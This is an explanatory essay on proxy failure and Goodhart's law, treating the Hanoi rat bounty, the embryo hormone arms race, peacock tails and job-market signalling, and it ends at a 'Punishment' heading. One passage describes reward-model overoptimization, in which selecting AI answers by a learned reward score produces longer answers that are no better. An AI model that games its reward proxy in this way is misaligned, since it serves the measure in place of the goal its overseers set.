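# Proxy treadmills and proxy cascades: how measures fail over time in organisms, brains, institutions and AI training

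## What is proxy failure, and what are the treadmill and the cascade?

Proxy failure happens when a measure drifts away from the goal it stands for because someone or something rewards or selects on the measure. For example, schools under pressure to raise test scores find ways to do so, but the pupils may learn no more than before. Economists, biologists and, more recently, AI researchers have described similar problems under many names, and a group of four researchers now argues that one mechanism causes them all.

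*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) opens with an example from Hanoi, drawing on the historian Michael G. Vann. In the spring of 1902, French colonial officials who feared bubonic plague began to pay rat catchers for every corpse they delivered. Deliveries rose exponentially, reaching 20,112 rats on 21 June alone according to Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*, yet the population underground seemed as large as ever. The heaps of corpses became a nuisance, so the officials switched to paying one cent a tail and opened the scheme to the whole city. Soon tailless rats were running through the streets, perhaps because residents had let them live so that they would breed. Some people also farmed rats for their tails. When the officials ended the programme, the farmers released their now worthless rats and the rat population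 surged. Saigoneer warns that the records are disorganised and incomplete, so the scale of the farming is hard to judge.

Four terms recur in the analysis. The regulator is whatever rewards or selects, here the colonial government. Its goal is the state it seeks, or behaves as if it sought: fewer rats. The agents are whatever the regulator rewards or selects, here the people of Hanoi, and the proxy is the observable thing it uses in place of the goal, first corpses and then tails. A way of raising the proxy that does not raise the goal in proportion is a hack. John and colleagues fit the same four terms to cases that have little else in common:

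| Case | Regulator | Goal | Proxy | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi bounty | Colonial government | Fewer rats | Corpses, then tails | Residents |
| School testing | Government, funders | Knowledge and skills | Test scores | Teachers, schools |
| Web search | Search provider | Relevant results | Score from the ranking algorithm | Websites |
| Mate choice | Peahens | Fit offspring | The peacock's tail | Peacocks |
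| Addiction | The brain's system for ranking actions | The person's well-being | Dopamine signals | Neural representations of actions and stimuli |

The scheme doesn't require a mind. A peahen need not have any idea of her offspring's fitness. Biologists describe her as if she pursued it because this explains her behaviour, a practice they call teleonomy. Agents can be just as passive. They need only more than one way of producing the proxy and feedback that can favour one way over another. Since failure is always relative to some goal, disputes about whose goal counts are to be expected.

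The best-known older statements of proxy failure are about human institutions. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, on monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and distort the processes it monitors. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes both. The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase of Goodhart and is much more absolute than the original.

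### Why regulators use proxies at all

To reward the goal directly, Hanoi's officials would have needed a continuous census of rats in the sewers, which was not feasible. Even a perfect census would not have shown them whom to pay for a fall in the total, so each resident could have left the work to the neighbours. A regulator can only reward what it can observe and attribute, a constraint that John and colleagues call the limit of legibility.

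Proxies are also limited by imperfect prediction. To always track a complex goal, a proxy would have to reflect every consequence of everything the agents might do, including things nobody has yet thought of doing, and that would require a perfect model of the future.

A regulator is also limited by the need to choose. To pick the better of any two options without contradicting itself, it has to rank them, and a consistent ranking amounts to placing the options on a single scale. The scale may summarise many inputs, as an academic impact factor does. The objective function of an AI system, the quantity that its training raises or lowers, does the same. John and colleagues grant that some goals, especially social ones, do not fit on one scale. In their terms, I think poor sight and poor foresight explain why a proxy contains errors, while the need to rank explains why a regulator reduces what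 it does know to one number.

### When the pressure arises

A proxy can be imperfect for years without doing harm. A thermometer outside a window is an imperfect guide to the weather across a city, but the weather does not change in response to the reading. John and colleagues argue that pressure towards failure arises when two conditions both hold. First, feedback based on the proxy must have consequences for the agents, whether in money or in offspring. Second, the system must be complex, in the sense that many causal routes lead to the proxy or to the goal, and some lead to one without the other.

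They draw this as a causal diagram with three kinds of cause. In Hanoi, clearing away the food waste that rats live on would have served the goal but earned no bounty, so it counts as a cause of the goal only. Killing a sewer rat and handing in its tail was a cause of both the goal and the proxy. Cutting off a live rat's tail and releasing the rat was a cause of the proxy only. The officials paid for tails because they wanted more rats killed, but a tail from a live rat earned the same cent as one from a dead rat. The bounty therefore drew effort towards the easiest ways to produce tails, and possibly away from unpaid work that would have helped. Rat farming went beyond the basic diagram because it added rats, so it increased the proxy while working against the goal. In milder cases, the effort is only wasted.

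We should expect agents to find ways of raising the proxy without raising the goal, partly because these often seem to take fewer resources than actions that raise both, and agents under pressure look for such savings. They don't need to search deliberately, since random variation and selection will eventually produce the same actions. Rewards also change the circumstances in which the proxy has to work. When the officials chose to pay for tails, a tail was good evidence of a dead rat, but the payments helped to make that evidence unreliable.

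This argument is weakest in the step from complexity to failure. John and colleagues claim that the more causal routes a system contains, the less likely it is that the best way to raise the proxy is also the best way to serve the goal. This is plausible, and they give several reasons for it, but they acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested it.

Pressure on a proxy also does not always make it fail. The term "proxy failure" is modelled on "market failure" and, like it, covers partial cases. Many things can limit or prevent failure. Some signals depend physically on the quality they reveal, so an agent cannot fake them. Where only relative standing matters, every agent may inflate its score while the ranking stays informative. A regulator may also tolerate a fair amount of noise. In their account, selection on the regulator itself matters most. Oliver Braganza, the last author, gave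 an example in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) of a firm whose failed performance indicators lead it to make unusable products. Such a firm will not survive in the market, and its managers know this.

Distinguishing pressure from failure makes the general claim harder to test, though, because anyone who believes in the pressure can attribute a broken proxy to it and a proxy that holds to some constraint. A long list of broken proxies is therefore weak evidence for the claim. Better evidence would be signs of the pressure in cases where the proxy held, or accurate predictions of which proxies will break.

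### Treadmill, chain, cascade and appropriation

In a proxy treadmill, agents hack a proxy, the regulator responds, and the agents hack the new arrangement, round after round. The regulator may demand more of the same proxy (escalation) or alter the proxy and add new ones (elaboration). The idea is older than the general account. McCoy and Haig (2020) proposed it in *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice* to explain elaborate mating displays and the hormone signals by which embryos pass a mother's screening in early pregnancy.

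Hanoi is a poor example of the treadmill. The officials changed the proxy once, from corpses to tails, but according to John and colleagues they did so because the corpses were piling up, and the change made hacking easier. They gave up when they discovered the hacks. Twitter bots are a better example. As McCoy and Haig describe it, bots find ways to fake each sign of a human user, so the detection algorithms must look for another. Bots must also keep faking the old signs to avoid detection, so both sides become more elaborate.

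The other three terms describe systems with several levels. In a proxy chain, the proxy that one level sets becomes the goal of the level below. A company that wants to make a profit may judge its sales department by revenue, and the department may judge its staff by the number of phone calls they make.

In a proxy cascade, John and colleagues claim, a firm constraint at the top of such a chain limits proxy failure at every level below. For example, a company risks bankruptcy if its departments drift too far from profit, so managers have reason to keep the departments' proxies sound, and department heads have reason to do the same for their staff.

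In a proxy cascade, each higher level constrains the proxies at the level below. The term can be misread as a failure that spreads from one level to the next, or as any stack of proxies, and "cascade of proxies" is sometimes used in that looser sense. If nothing firmly constrains the top level, the argument for the cascade gives no reason to expect the lower-level proxies to stay reliable. The argument so far rests on reasoning from examples, and its application to biology is presented only as "initial ideas" that need substantial further research.

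Proxy appropriation is the use of a failed or hacked proxy at one level to serve a goal at another. For example, sweetness evolved as a proxy for nutritional value, but dieters buy aspartame because it activates the sweet receptor while providing few calories.

McCoy is an author of both papers. The 2024 paper, published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with commentaries by other researchers and a reply, takes the treadmill from biology and makes it part of a general account that also covers brains, firms and governments. The account is verbal and has no formal model. Economists and others have formal models of their own versions of the problem, but John and colleagues concede that it is unclear how those models relate to one another or what a formal model of the shared mechanism would look like.

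### The four Goodhart types

AI researchers had already classified proxy failures differently. Manheim and Garrabrant, building on an earlier discussion by Garrabrant, sort them by why the proxy diverges from the goal.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy M equals the goal G plus a random error:

M = G + error

Selecting for high M then selects for both high G and lucky errors. If G and the error are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread, a candidate with an M of 4 has an expected G of 2. An employer who hires the top scorer on a test is selecting partly for luck, so the hire will on average be better than a random one but less able than the score suggests. Any inexact measure leaves such a gap.

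In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a range where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge might read correctly up to its design limit but too low beyond it, so anyone who relied on it would underestimate the damage from stronger winds.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. A teacher who raises students' grades, for example, changes the measure without improving what they have learned. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a possible example from AI, in which a reward model (a model trained to predict raters' judgements) scores another model's answers. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and selecting answers by that score then yields longer answers that are no better. The paper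 treats causal Goodhart as a generalisation of the regressional type, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for interventions.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when an agent with its own goals responds to the regulator's measure in a way that makes the measure fail. The rat farmers of Hanoi are an example.

John and colleagues regroup regressional and extremal Goodhart as problems of inference, in which the regulator misreads an unchanged world, and causal and adversarial Goodhart as problems of control, in which someone's action changes the world. They argue that all four types come under their general mechanism once a regulator acts on a faulty inference.

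The classification explains why a proxy fails at one moment, but not how the regulator then responds or how the agents respond to that. Manheim and Garrabrant come closest to describing this sequence in a model where an agent chooses its own metric after seeing the regulator's, and they note that there are "clearly further dynamics worth exploring".

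## How does an arms race over a proxy unfold?

At least 22% of human embryos, and perhaps more than 70%, die in the first month after conception, the most dangerous month of a human life. McCoy and Haig, who built the idea of the proxy treadmill around this case, argue that many of these deaths occur because the mother's body screens embryos. Pregnancy takes a lot of a mother's resources, so in evolutionary terms she does better if her body ends an unhealthy pregnancy early and saves those resources for a healthier embryo, but even an unhealthy embryo does better if it survives. The mother's body is the regulator, its goal is healthy offspring, the embryos are the agents, and the proxy is a hormone.

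### The hormone test

Pregnancy depends on progesterone, which maintains the lining of the uterus. In the early weeks, progesterone comes from the corpus luteum, which forms in the ovary from the follicle that released the egg. In most mammals, the corpus luteum needs luteinizing hormone (LH) from the mother's pituitary gland to keep working, so her body could end a pregnancy by withdrawing LH. In humans, the amount of LH the corpus luteum needs rises steeply after ovulation. Unless something meets that need, progesterone falls, and about two weeks after ovulation the uterus sheds its lining along with any embryo in it.

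Human embryos survive this point by making their own hormone, chorionic gonadotropin (CG), which closely resembles LH and keeps the corpus luteum producing progesterone. According to *Selfish evolution of placental hormones*, the CG gene is already active in some embryos at the two-cell stage, and CG can appear in the mother's blood six days after fertilisation. By about the seventh week, the placenta makes enough progesterone that the pregnancy no longer depends on the corpus luteum.

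McCoy and Haig conjecture that CG began as a forgery of LH. An embryo that made its own version of LH could keep the corpus luteum going even if the mother's body withdrew support, bypassing whatever screening existed before. Mothers then evolved the steep rise in the LH requirement, which only an embryo with plenty of CG could meet. This made CG output a test of the embryo. CG is a protein with sugars attached, and an embryo that cannot build proteins or attach sugars properly will struggle to make much of it, so high output was some guide to health.

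Embryos then evolved ways to raise CG without being any healthier. Extra copies of the CG gene raised production, and changes to the molecule made it last longer in the blood. Either change gave an embryo an advantage over equally healthy embryos without it, until the change spread to the whole population. On this account, mothers then raised the requirement again, and embryos must now produce very large amounts of CG just to avoid being shed at the next menstruation.

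### Evidence and reconstruction

Good genetic evidence supports the embryo's side of the arms race. *New discoveries on the biology and detection of human chorionic gonadotropin* describes Maston and Ruvolo's comparison of DNA from 14 primates. Lemurs and their relatives have no CG genes. The genes appear in early simians, the group that includes monkeys and apes, and change further in later lineages. The number of sugar chains rises from three on the LH of lemur-like primates to five on the CG of early simians and six on the CG of more advanced simians.

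*LHCGR phamacodynamic effects during follicular maturation* explains how the molecule changed. The CG genes probably arose through repeated duplication of an LH gene. A mutation then removed the signal that tells the cell to stop building the protein, which added a tail of about 30 amino acids. The tail carries many of the sugars that keep the molecule in circulation. LH has a half-life of 21 to 25 minutes, while figures for human CG range from 11 to 462 hours, so even the lowest CG figure is about 26 times that of LH. Horses evolved a CG separately, also with an extra tail, and a horse clears its LH from the blood 5.7 times faster than its CG. The same change arising independently in two lineages is better evidence of a common pressure than a change in one.

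McCoy and Haig count six copies of the CG gene in humans and three in rhesus macaques. But according to *The evolution and genomic landscape of CGB1 and CGB2 genes*, only four of the six human copies encode the relevant part of CG. The other two would make a quite different protein, which nobody had isolated when that paper was written.

Hallast, Saarela and colleagues (2008), in *High divergence in primate-specific duplicated regions*, compared humans with chimpanzees and found that these genes are also still changing. *Genomics and genetics of gonadotropin beta-subunit genes* attributes much of the variation to gene conversion, in which one gene copy overwrites part of a neighbouring copy, so rapid change in these genes does not have to come from an arms race.

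The mother's side of the arms race is mostly inferred. The best evidence is that the steep rise in the LH requirement does not occur in mammals that lack CG. This suggests that the requirement and CG evolved together, but it does not show which changed first or how many rounds there were. McCoy and Haig present the mother's later countermeasures as a prediction of their theory. They also assume that embryos with more CG were once healthier, which the gene sequences cannot show.

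According to *Genomics and genetics of gonadotropin beta-subunit genes*, human pregnancies tolerate large differences in chorionic gonadotropin (CG) between individuals. This fits the idea that embryos need a threshold amount of CG better than the idea that every extra unit improves their chances, since embryos above a threshold could differ widely without consequence.

*Selfish evolution of placental hormones* also offers a competing explanation, which it calls gestational drive. A driving gene spreads by increasing its own share of the offspring, whether or not it benefits the organism that carries it. A placental hormone gene could do this if embryos that lacked it were more likely to be miscarried. The same duplications and dependence on CG might then have evolved from a conflict in which the mother's body never used the hormone as a proxy for quality.

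### Instability, escalation and elaboration

John and colleagues add instability to escalation and elaboration as a third hallmark of a treadmill. The system does not settle, because agents keep finding new ways to raise the proxy and each response by the regulator creates new openings. The rise in hormone output and the size of the peacock's tail are examples of escalation. The tail's complex shape is an example of elaboration, and so is universities asking about activities outside class when they no longer learn much from test scores.

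Escalation and elaboration can be hard to separate. John and colleagues count the longer half-life of CG as elaboration because the molecule's structure changed. But the longer half-life mattered because it raised the concentration of CG, which is escalation. The regulator's response may be a better way to tell the two apart than the agent's. The test has escalated if the mother's body requires more CG, and has been elaborated if her body begins to respond to a second hormone.

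A regulator can make progress on a proxy treadmill, despite what the name suggests. John and colleagues cite the history of medicines in the twentieth century, when drug companies kept finding ways around regulations and governments kept writing new ones. The rules became more complicated, but medicines became far safer than when people sold arsenic as a universal cure. McCoy and Haig also accept that honest assessment can survive if the examiner stays a step ahead. We should therefore expect a treadmill to bring repeated effort and growing complexity, but the goal may or may not suffer.

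### Why a useless proxy can linger

McCoy and Haig argue that a peahen, the regulator in this case, often has to keep using a proxy after it has stopped carrying information. Suppose that tails no longer indicate health, and one peahen starts to ignore them. Her sons may have short tails, and other peahens will still reject short-tailed males. She would benefit if all the others changed at the same time, but she is worse off if she changes first. Females therefore still demand long tails while adding new tests, and McCoy and Haig call this leftover demand "aesthetic residue".

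This first-mover disadvantage less clearly protects the CG test, because no rival mothers judge the same embryo. A simpler obstacle may protect it. Early pregnancy now depends on CG, so a mother's body could not do without the hormone unless it also lowered the requirement or supplied more LH.

John and colleagues add two reasons a poor proxy can persist that don't involve rivals. There may be slack, meaning the proxy harms the regulator too little for selection to remove it. Better information may also take more time or resources to get than it is worth. An employer can read a grade in seconds, whereas a month's trial of every applicant would be expensive, so relying on grades can be sensible even if they are a weak proxy.

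Both papers compare the peahen's problem with Princeton University's attempt to halt grade inflation. Average grades at universities had been rising steadily, and in 2004 Princeton adopted a policy to lower its own. No peer institution followed. Critics pointed out that low grades could harm Princeton's students in job applications, and some students chose to go elsewhere, perhaps because of the grading. Princeton abandoned the policy in 2014.

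The comparison is inexact because a peahen who ignores tails has stopped using the proxy, whereas Princeton kept its grades and tried to make them more informative. In both cases, though, outsiders continue to judge by the old standard. An employer who treats a B from Princeton like a B from anywhere else penalises Princeton's graduates for its stricter grading. The episode shows how a reformer can lose by acting alone, but it is one policy at one university, and it does not show that inflated grades had become useless.

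### Runaway selection

The peahen's dilemma comes from the biologist Ronald Fisher, whose 1930 account of "runaway" selection also explains how a preference for an uninformative trait could spread. In his account, peacocks differ in tail length, peahens differ in how strongly they prefer long tails, and both differences are heritable. Peahens with the preference mate with long-tailed males, and their chicks tend to inherit genes for both long tails and the preference. Only the sons grow the tails and only the daughters show the preference, but both sexes can carry both sets of genes.

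Long-tailed sons then win more mates. They pass on their genes for long tails and their mothers' genes for preferring long tails. As the preference becomes more common, a long tail brings an even greater advantage, which spreads the preference further. This can happen even if a long tail never indicates health. The process slows when the tail harms survival enough to cancel the gain in mating.

John and colleagues describe runaway selection as one possible instance of a more general process, the treadmill. The treadmill requires only a conflict of interest between low-quality males, who gain by looking better than they are, and choosy females, who gain by detecting the exaggeration. Because the trait and the preference need not be inherited together, or at all, the idea can extend to universities and Twitter bots.

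However, the claim that one contains the other is doubtful. In pure runaway selection, no male fakes anything and no female looks for better information, so the tail does not escalate through rounds of hack and response. Nonacs, in a commentary on the paper, argues that a peahen's true goal is the fitness of her offspring, which itself depends on the tail. If so, the tail has not failed as a proxy, since it predicts the attractiveness her sons will need. John and colleagues accept this as a valid way to see the case, but point out that a neighbouring population in which predators caught the males with the longest tails would use less energy on display and have higher average fitness.

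### Inflation and information

A rising proxy need not be losing information. The following calculation is an invented illustration, not a model of any real population. Each agent has a quality q with a variance of 1. The regulator sees only a proxy M, which is quality plus a hack h:

M = q + h

If h varies independently of q, with standard deviation s, then

correlation between M and q = 1 / √(1 + s²)

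A correlation of 1 means the proxy ranks the agents perfectly by quality, and 0 means it has no linear relationship with quality.

| What the agents do | What the regulator uses | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| All add the same hack | One proxy | 1.00 |
| Hacks vary, s = 1 | One proxy | 0.71 |
| Hacks vary, s = 2 | One proxy | 0.45 |
| Hacks vary, s = 2 for each proxy | Average of two proxies | 0.58 |
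| Hacks vary, s = 2 for each proxy | Average of four proxies | 0.71 |

When every agent's hack adds the same amount to its proxy score, the proxy inflates but remains fully informative, however large the hack. A regulator that raises its pass mark by that amount will choose the same agents as before. McCoy and Haig give a similar example with imaginary birds whose females prefer red feathers. If males evolve a feather structure that makes them look 25% redder, females can raise their standard by 25%.

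Harmless inflation can still be wasteful. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, so the newborns must race to reach one. John and colleagues describe these newborns as having exceptionally strong forearms. If all of them had forearms half the size, the same ones would win and every newborn would save energy.

Hacking lowers the correlation between the proxy and quality because some agents hack more than others. With s = 2, these differences account for most of the variation in the proxy, and the correlation falls to 0.45. The differences may be temporary. Suppose a mutation adds 2 units to the proxy and spreads through a population regardless of quality. When half the agents have it, the hack has a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation is 0.71. Once all of them have it, the correlation returns to 1. McCoy and Haig suggest that something like this happened in dwarf mongooses,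 which do handstands to leave their scent marks higher and so seem larger. Once every male could do it, the height of a mark would again have indicated body size.

Raising the pass mark therefore fully corrects for uniform inflation, but it doesn't restore the correlation when agents hack by different amounts. To restore it, the regulator needs new information. Averaging in a second proxy that is hacked just as heavily but independently raises the correlation only from 0.45 to 0.58, because the two errors only partly cancel. Reaching 0.90 would take about 17 such proxies. If each agent hacks every proxy by the same amount, the errors don't cancel and the correlation stays at 0.45. A proxy that nobody has yet learned to hack would help far more, so the regulator has reason to keep looking for one.

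The result also depends on who hacks. McCoy and Haig expect low-quality males to have more to gain from exaggeration, and if they exaggerate more, the proxy will lose more information than the table suggests. If inflating a signal is so demanding that only healthy males can do it, the effect may be the reverse. The arithmetic also assumes that the proxy has no upper limit. Grades have one, so when most students approach the top mark, even uniformly generous grading hides differences between them.

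### How to recognise a treadmill

An extravagant signal could have come from a treadmill, from simple inflation, or from a process that stopped long ago. Researchers can tell which of these produced it only from the sequence of changes.

| Process | Level of the proxy | Link between proxy and goal | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple inflation | Rises | Holds steady | Raises the pass mark |
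| Settled equilibrium | Stops changing | Holds steady, perhaps at a weak level | Keeps the same test |
| Treadmill | Rises in rounds, or new proxies appear | Weakens after a hack and recovers at least partly after the response | Raises, alters or adds to the test after each hack |

The strongest evidence would therefore be a record of at least two full rounds, with the link between proxy and goal measured throughout. It should also show that the regulator changed the test because the link had weakened. Complexity alone is poor evidence, since biological systems can grow more complex just by accumulating neutral mutations.

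Existing theory does not settle how often treadmills should occur. John and colleagues note that economists and ecologists usually build formal models to find an equilibrium in an unchanging world, where any gap between proxy and goal has already reached its final size. Such a model would not show a treadmill even if one existed, but this limitation is not evidence that treadmills exist. In a commentary on their paper, the evolutionary biologist Keith Harris points out that biologists had long suggested that signals might inflate until others replaced them, but had not modelled the process.

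Harris sketches how the outcome might depend on three rates: how fast the signal grows, how fast the cost of producing it falls, and how fast receivers change their preferences. If costs stay fixed and receivers adjust quickly, a costly signal can remain stable. If costs fall faster than the signal grows, even costly signals should eventually inflate and a treadmill becomes likely, unless something else keeps the signal's growth very slow. If receivers adjust slowly, inflated signals would last longer and the treadmill would turn more slowly. To test this sketch, a biologist would need to measure all three rates.

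The most useful tests of the embryo case concern the mother. McCoy and Haig predict that where placental hormones have evolved to manipulate the mother's physiology, the binding sites of her receptors will have evolved rapidly to resist them. Evidence of this would reveal the mother's countermoves, which cannot be seen in the CG genes. It would not by itself establish a proxy treadmill, though, because mothers might also evolve resistance to a hormone that had never indicated quality. Researchers would also need to show that CG output predicts an embryo's health, and that each new hack weakened the prediction until the mother's requirement changed.

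## When do costs or physical limits keep a signal honest?

Some proxies stay informative even though agents would gain by faking them. Biologists call a signal honest if it stays informative on average about the quality the receiver cares about. Signalling theory, which economists and biologists developed largely separately, tries to explain when signals are honest. The signaller is an agent, the receiver is the regulator, and the signal is the proxy. This theory is the main reason to expect proxies in nature to stay informative. Its simplest version is about job applicants.

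### Spence's job market

An employer cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed that education can reveal this even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that more productive people find it easier to get.

A university handout, *Spence's Job Market Signaling Model*, gives a numerical example. Low-productivity workers produce 1 and high-productivity workers produce 2. An amount of education y costs a low-productivity worker y and a high-productivity worker half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else, so workers have no reason to choose any amount other than zero or y*.

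A low type ends up with 2 − y* with the education and 1 without it, and so stays out if y* is above 1. A high type ends up with 2 − y*/2 and gets the education if y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two types. As the lecture notes *Signaling and Screening* (2009) point out, there are infinitely many such equilibria, and the model doesn't determine which one occurs.

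If a unit of education costs the low type c_L and the high type c_H, and the extra wage is 1, the thresholds that work are

1/c_L < y* < 1/c_H

This range exists only if c_L is greater than c_H, so waste alone does not keep the signal honest. If education cost everyone 10 a unit, it would be very wasteful, but low types would still meet any threshold that high types would meet.

Signallers can also differ in how much they benefit. If a unit of signal costs everyone 1, but the reward is worth 1 to a low type and 2 to a high type, the same thresholds work. This version suits begging chicks, because a hungry chick gains more from a meal than a well-fed one, even if calling costs both the same. For a signal that can vary continuously to stay honest, a little more signalling must cost low-quality signallers more than high-quality ones, or benefit them less.

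An honest signal can leave both types of worker worse off than no signal would. Suppose half the workers are of each type. Without a signal, employers can't tell them apart and pay everyone the average of 1.5. With a threshold of 1.1, employers can tell them apart, but high types end up with 1.45 and low types with 1.

### What a hack does to the threshold

Now suppose low types can get the certificate at a lower cost, perhaps from a lax college, while high types still face a cost of 0.5 per unit.

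| Low type's cost per unit | Thresholds that separate the types | Least a high type must spend |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Between 1 and 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | Between 1.25 and 2 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | Between 1.67 and 2 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | None | No honest signal possible |

As the hack improves, the employer has to ask for more education, which is the escalation of a proxy treadmill. Once low types' cost falls to 0.6, high types have to spend at least 0.83 of the extra wage to distinguish themselves. At 0.5, no amount of education separates the two types, so the employer needs a different test, which is elaboration.

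A hack that everyone can use does much less damage. If education became half as expensive for both types, the working thresholds would move to between 2 and 4. The certificate would require more education, but the least a high type must spend to earn it would still be 0.50.

Costly signalling and the treadmill are therefore compatible. The classic models describe what happens while the difference in cost lasts, and the treadmill begins when agents erode that difference. This fits Harris's sketch, in which falling costs make a treadmill likely. In his commentary on John and colleagues, he notes that biological models usually treat a signal's marginal cost as fixed or leave it implicit. Even with fixed costs, he adds, a treadmill could start if receivers misperceive the signal. But a preference for a partly reliable signal can be stable, so receivers may keep using it despite some cheating.

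### The handicap principle

In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that peahens can trust the peacock's tail because it is a burden. In his view, a male that survives with a long tail has passed a test that would have killed a weaker male. Zahavi called this the handicap principle and held that waste itself made a signal reliable. He came to believe that the principle explained all biological signals, even those between cells in one body.

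The idea met strong objections at first. John Maynard Smith, an evolutionary biologist, objected that a female who chose a handicapped male would pass on his handicap to her offspring along with his good genes, and the benefit of the genes might not outweigh the harm of the handicap. Early models supported this objection, including one in which daughters inherited the father's quality without his ornament. Richard Dawkins complained that, by Zahavi's logic, selection should favour males with one leg and one eye.

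In 1977 Zahavi suggested a different explanation, in which males adjust their displays to their own condition and a display of a given size costs a weak male more than a strong one. This difference in cost is almost the same as Spence's condition. In 1990 Alan Grafen built a game-theoretic model on this basis and found an equilibrium in which better males advertise more because extra advertising costs them less. He concluded that Zahavi had been right and that honesty required waste. Grafen persuaded many biologists, and Maynard Smith apologised to Zahavi at a meeting of the Royal Society.

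Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen's model supports Zahavi's 1977 explanation and not the handicap principle. Males in the model invest in attracting mates rather than wasting resources, and a weak male displays less because a larger display would harm him more than it helped. The model's equations also concern marginal costs, so they cannot show that an honest signal must be costly overall.

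Grafen's companion paper on the genetics of mate choice did not settle Maynard Smith's objection either, because females in its model gained more offspring from good males but not better genes. Penn and Számadó cite a later model by Nöldeke and Samuelson that had an honest equilibrium only if females did not bear the cost of the males' advertising.

Some of this dispute is about words. If "handicap" means any display that reduces survival and harms weak males more, Grafen did model handicaps. Penn and Számadó accept that this redefinition would be harmless if people didn't then use it to defend the claim about waste. But the distinction matters in practice to anyone designing a test, because on Zahavi's original account a more burdensome test should be more reliable, while on Spence's the extra burden helps only if it falls mainly on people who ought to fail.

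### Honesty without waste

Spence's formula already allows an honest signal to be free. Suppose meeting an education threshold raises a worker's wage by 1, and each unit of education costs low types 1 and high types nothing. Any threshold above 1 unit then separates the two types. Nobody spends anything, because high types meet the threshold for free and low types would lose more by cheating than they would gain.

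*Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* reports a simulation in which microbes signal to their neighbours that they are ready to cooperate. Cooperators give off a baseline signal at no cost, but producing the same signal is costly for liars. Mutation could produce liars at any time, yet they persisted only when signalling and responding both had very low costs, and even then they were extremely rare.

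Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, worked out the general case. Suppose a signaller of quality q asks for an amount z of some resource, and the receiver would do best to give it ẑ. The signaller's fitness is the benefit B of the resource plus a trade-off T, which covers everything else that asking does to it. For honesty to be stable, the signaller's fitness must peak exactly at ẑ. This requires a trade-off of the form

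T = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …, with ε > 0

The term with B′ cancels the gain from asking for slightly more than ẑ. The squared term makes fitness fall if the signaller moves away from ẑ in either direction. D(q) is the effect of signalling on an honest signaller, which can be a cost, zero or a benefit. It shifts that signaller's whole fitness curve up or down without moving the peak, so it doesn't affect whether honesty is the best strategy.

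They found that free and beneficial honest signals are also possible when costs and benefits multiply, as they often do in nature, where a display may reduce survival but increase matings. In that case, as Thomas Getty had argued, the better signaller may even bear the larger cost. In an invented example, a display raises a male's number of mates from 1 to 1.25, but cuts a strong male's chance of survival from 0.80 to 0.65 and a weak male's from 0.40 to 0.30. The strong male loses more, 0.15 compared with 0.10, but his expected matings rise from 0.80 to about 0.81, while the weak male's fall from 0.40 to 0.375. Only the strong male gains by displaying, because he loses a smaller proportion of his chance of survival.

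*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) similarly concludes from a laboratory experiment that the potential cost of cheating keeps signals honest, and that honest signallers need not incur high costs.

Grafen's conclusion follows if we also assume that a stronger signal always costs more and that the lowest-quality signallers send no signal and bear no cost. Everyone who signals must then bear some cost. Penn and Számadó themselves allow that zero cost for the worst signallers may be biologically realistic. So honest signals may often be costly in practice, although their cost does not make them honest.

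The newer mathematics has limits too, because it shows which equilibria are possible but not which ones evolution will reach. Számadó and colleagues accept that partly or wholly dishonest equilibria may also exist. In some solutions that count as honest in such models, the signal's strength rises and then falls as quality increases, so a receiver could not work out the signaller's quality from it.

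Some evidence on peacocks seems to conflict with the handicap principle. Számadó and colleagues cite findings that the train does not hinder movement and that males with longer trains take off faster. But this comparison does not prove that the train has no cost, because stronger males might grow longer trains and still take off faster despite the extra weight. To measure the train's effect, researchers would need to change its length on the same male. The common finding that males with larger ornaments live longer has the same problem, since males in good condition may be able to grow larger ornaments and still live longer.

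### Physical limits

Other signals, which biologists call index signals, stay honest because an animal physically cannot produce a false one. The calls of toads and red deer stags indicate body size, apparently because anatomy limits the sounds a small animal can make. Spence used "index" for attributes an applicant cannot fake, such as height, and set them aside because they posed no puzzle.

A physical limit is often hard to tell from a high cost. Competing stags roar at each other repeatedly. Clutton-Brock and Albon suggested that weak stags can't keep up, whereas Nur and Hasson argued that they could roar more but would lose more than they gained. Penn and Számadó recommend calling such a signal a "putative" index until someone demonstrates the physical limit.

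Harris separates the two possibilities by asking what stops the signal from growing. The limit may be a high marginal cost that never falls, or a mechanism that fixes the signal's level whatever the cost. To establish the second, a researcher would have to show that the mechanism is unrelated to the cost of producing the signal. The answer affects how the signal might fail, since a less costly way of roaring would undermine a signal limited by cost but not one limited by throat size.

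A physical limit may not keep a signal honest permanently. An embryo needs working cells to make the hormone CG, yet embryos evolved ways to raise its level without being healthier.

Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry defended costly signalling in 2014 by proposing that physical constraints explain how an index signal stays honest, while costly signalling explains why it evolved. If bluffing is costly, selection may favour animals whose signals follow their quality. Számadó and colleagues agree that constraints can be the immediate mechanism, but they reject costly signalling as the explanation for why such signals evolved, because honest signals can evolve without being costly.

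### Punishment

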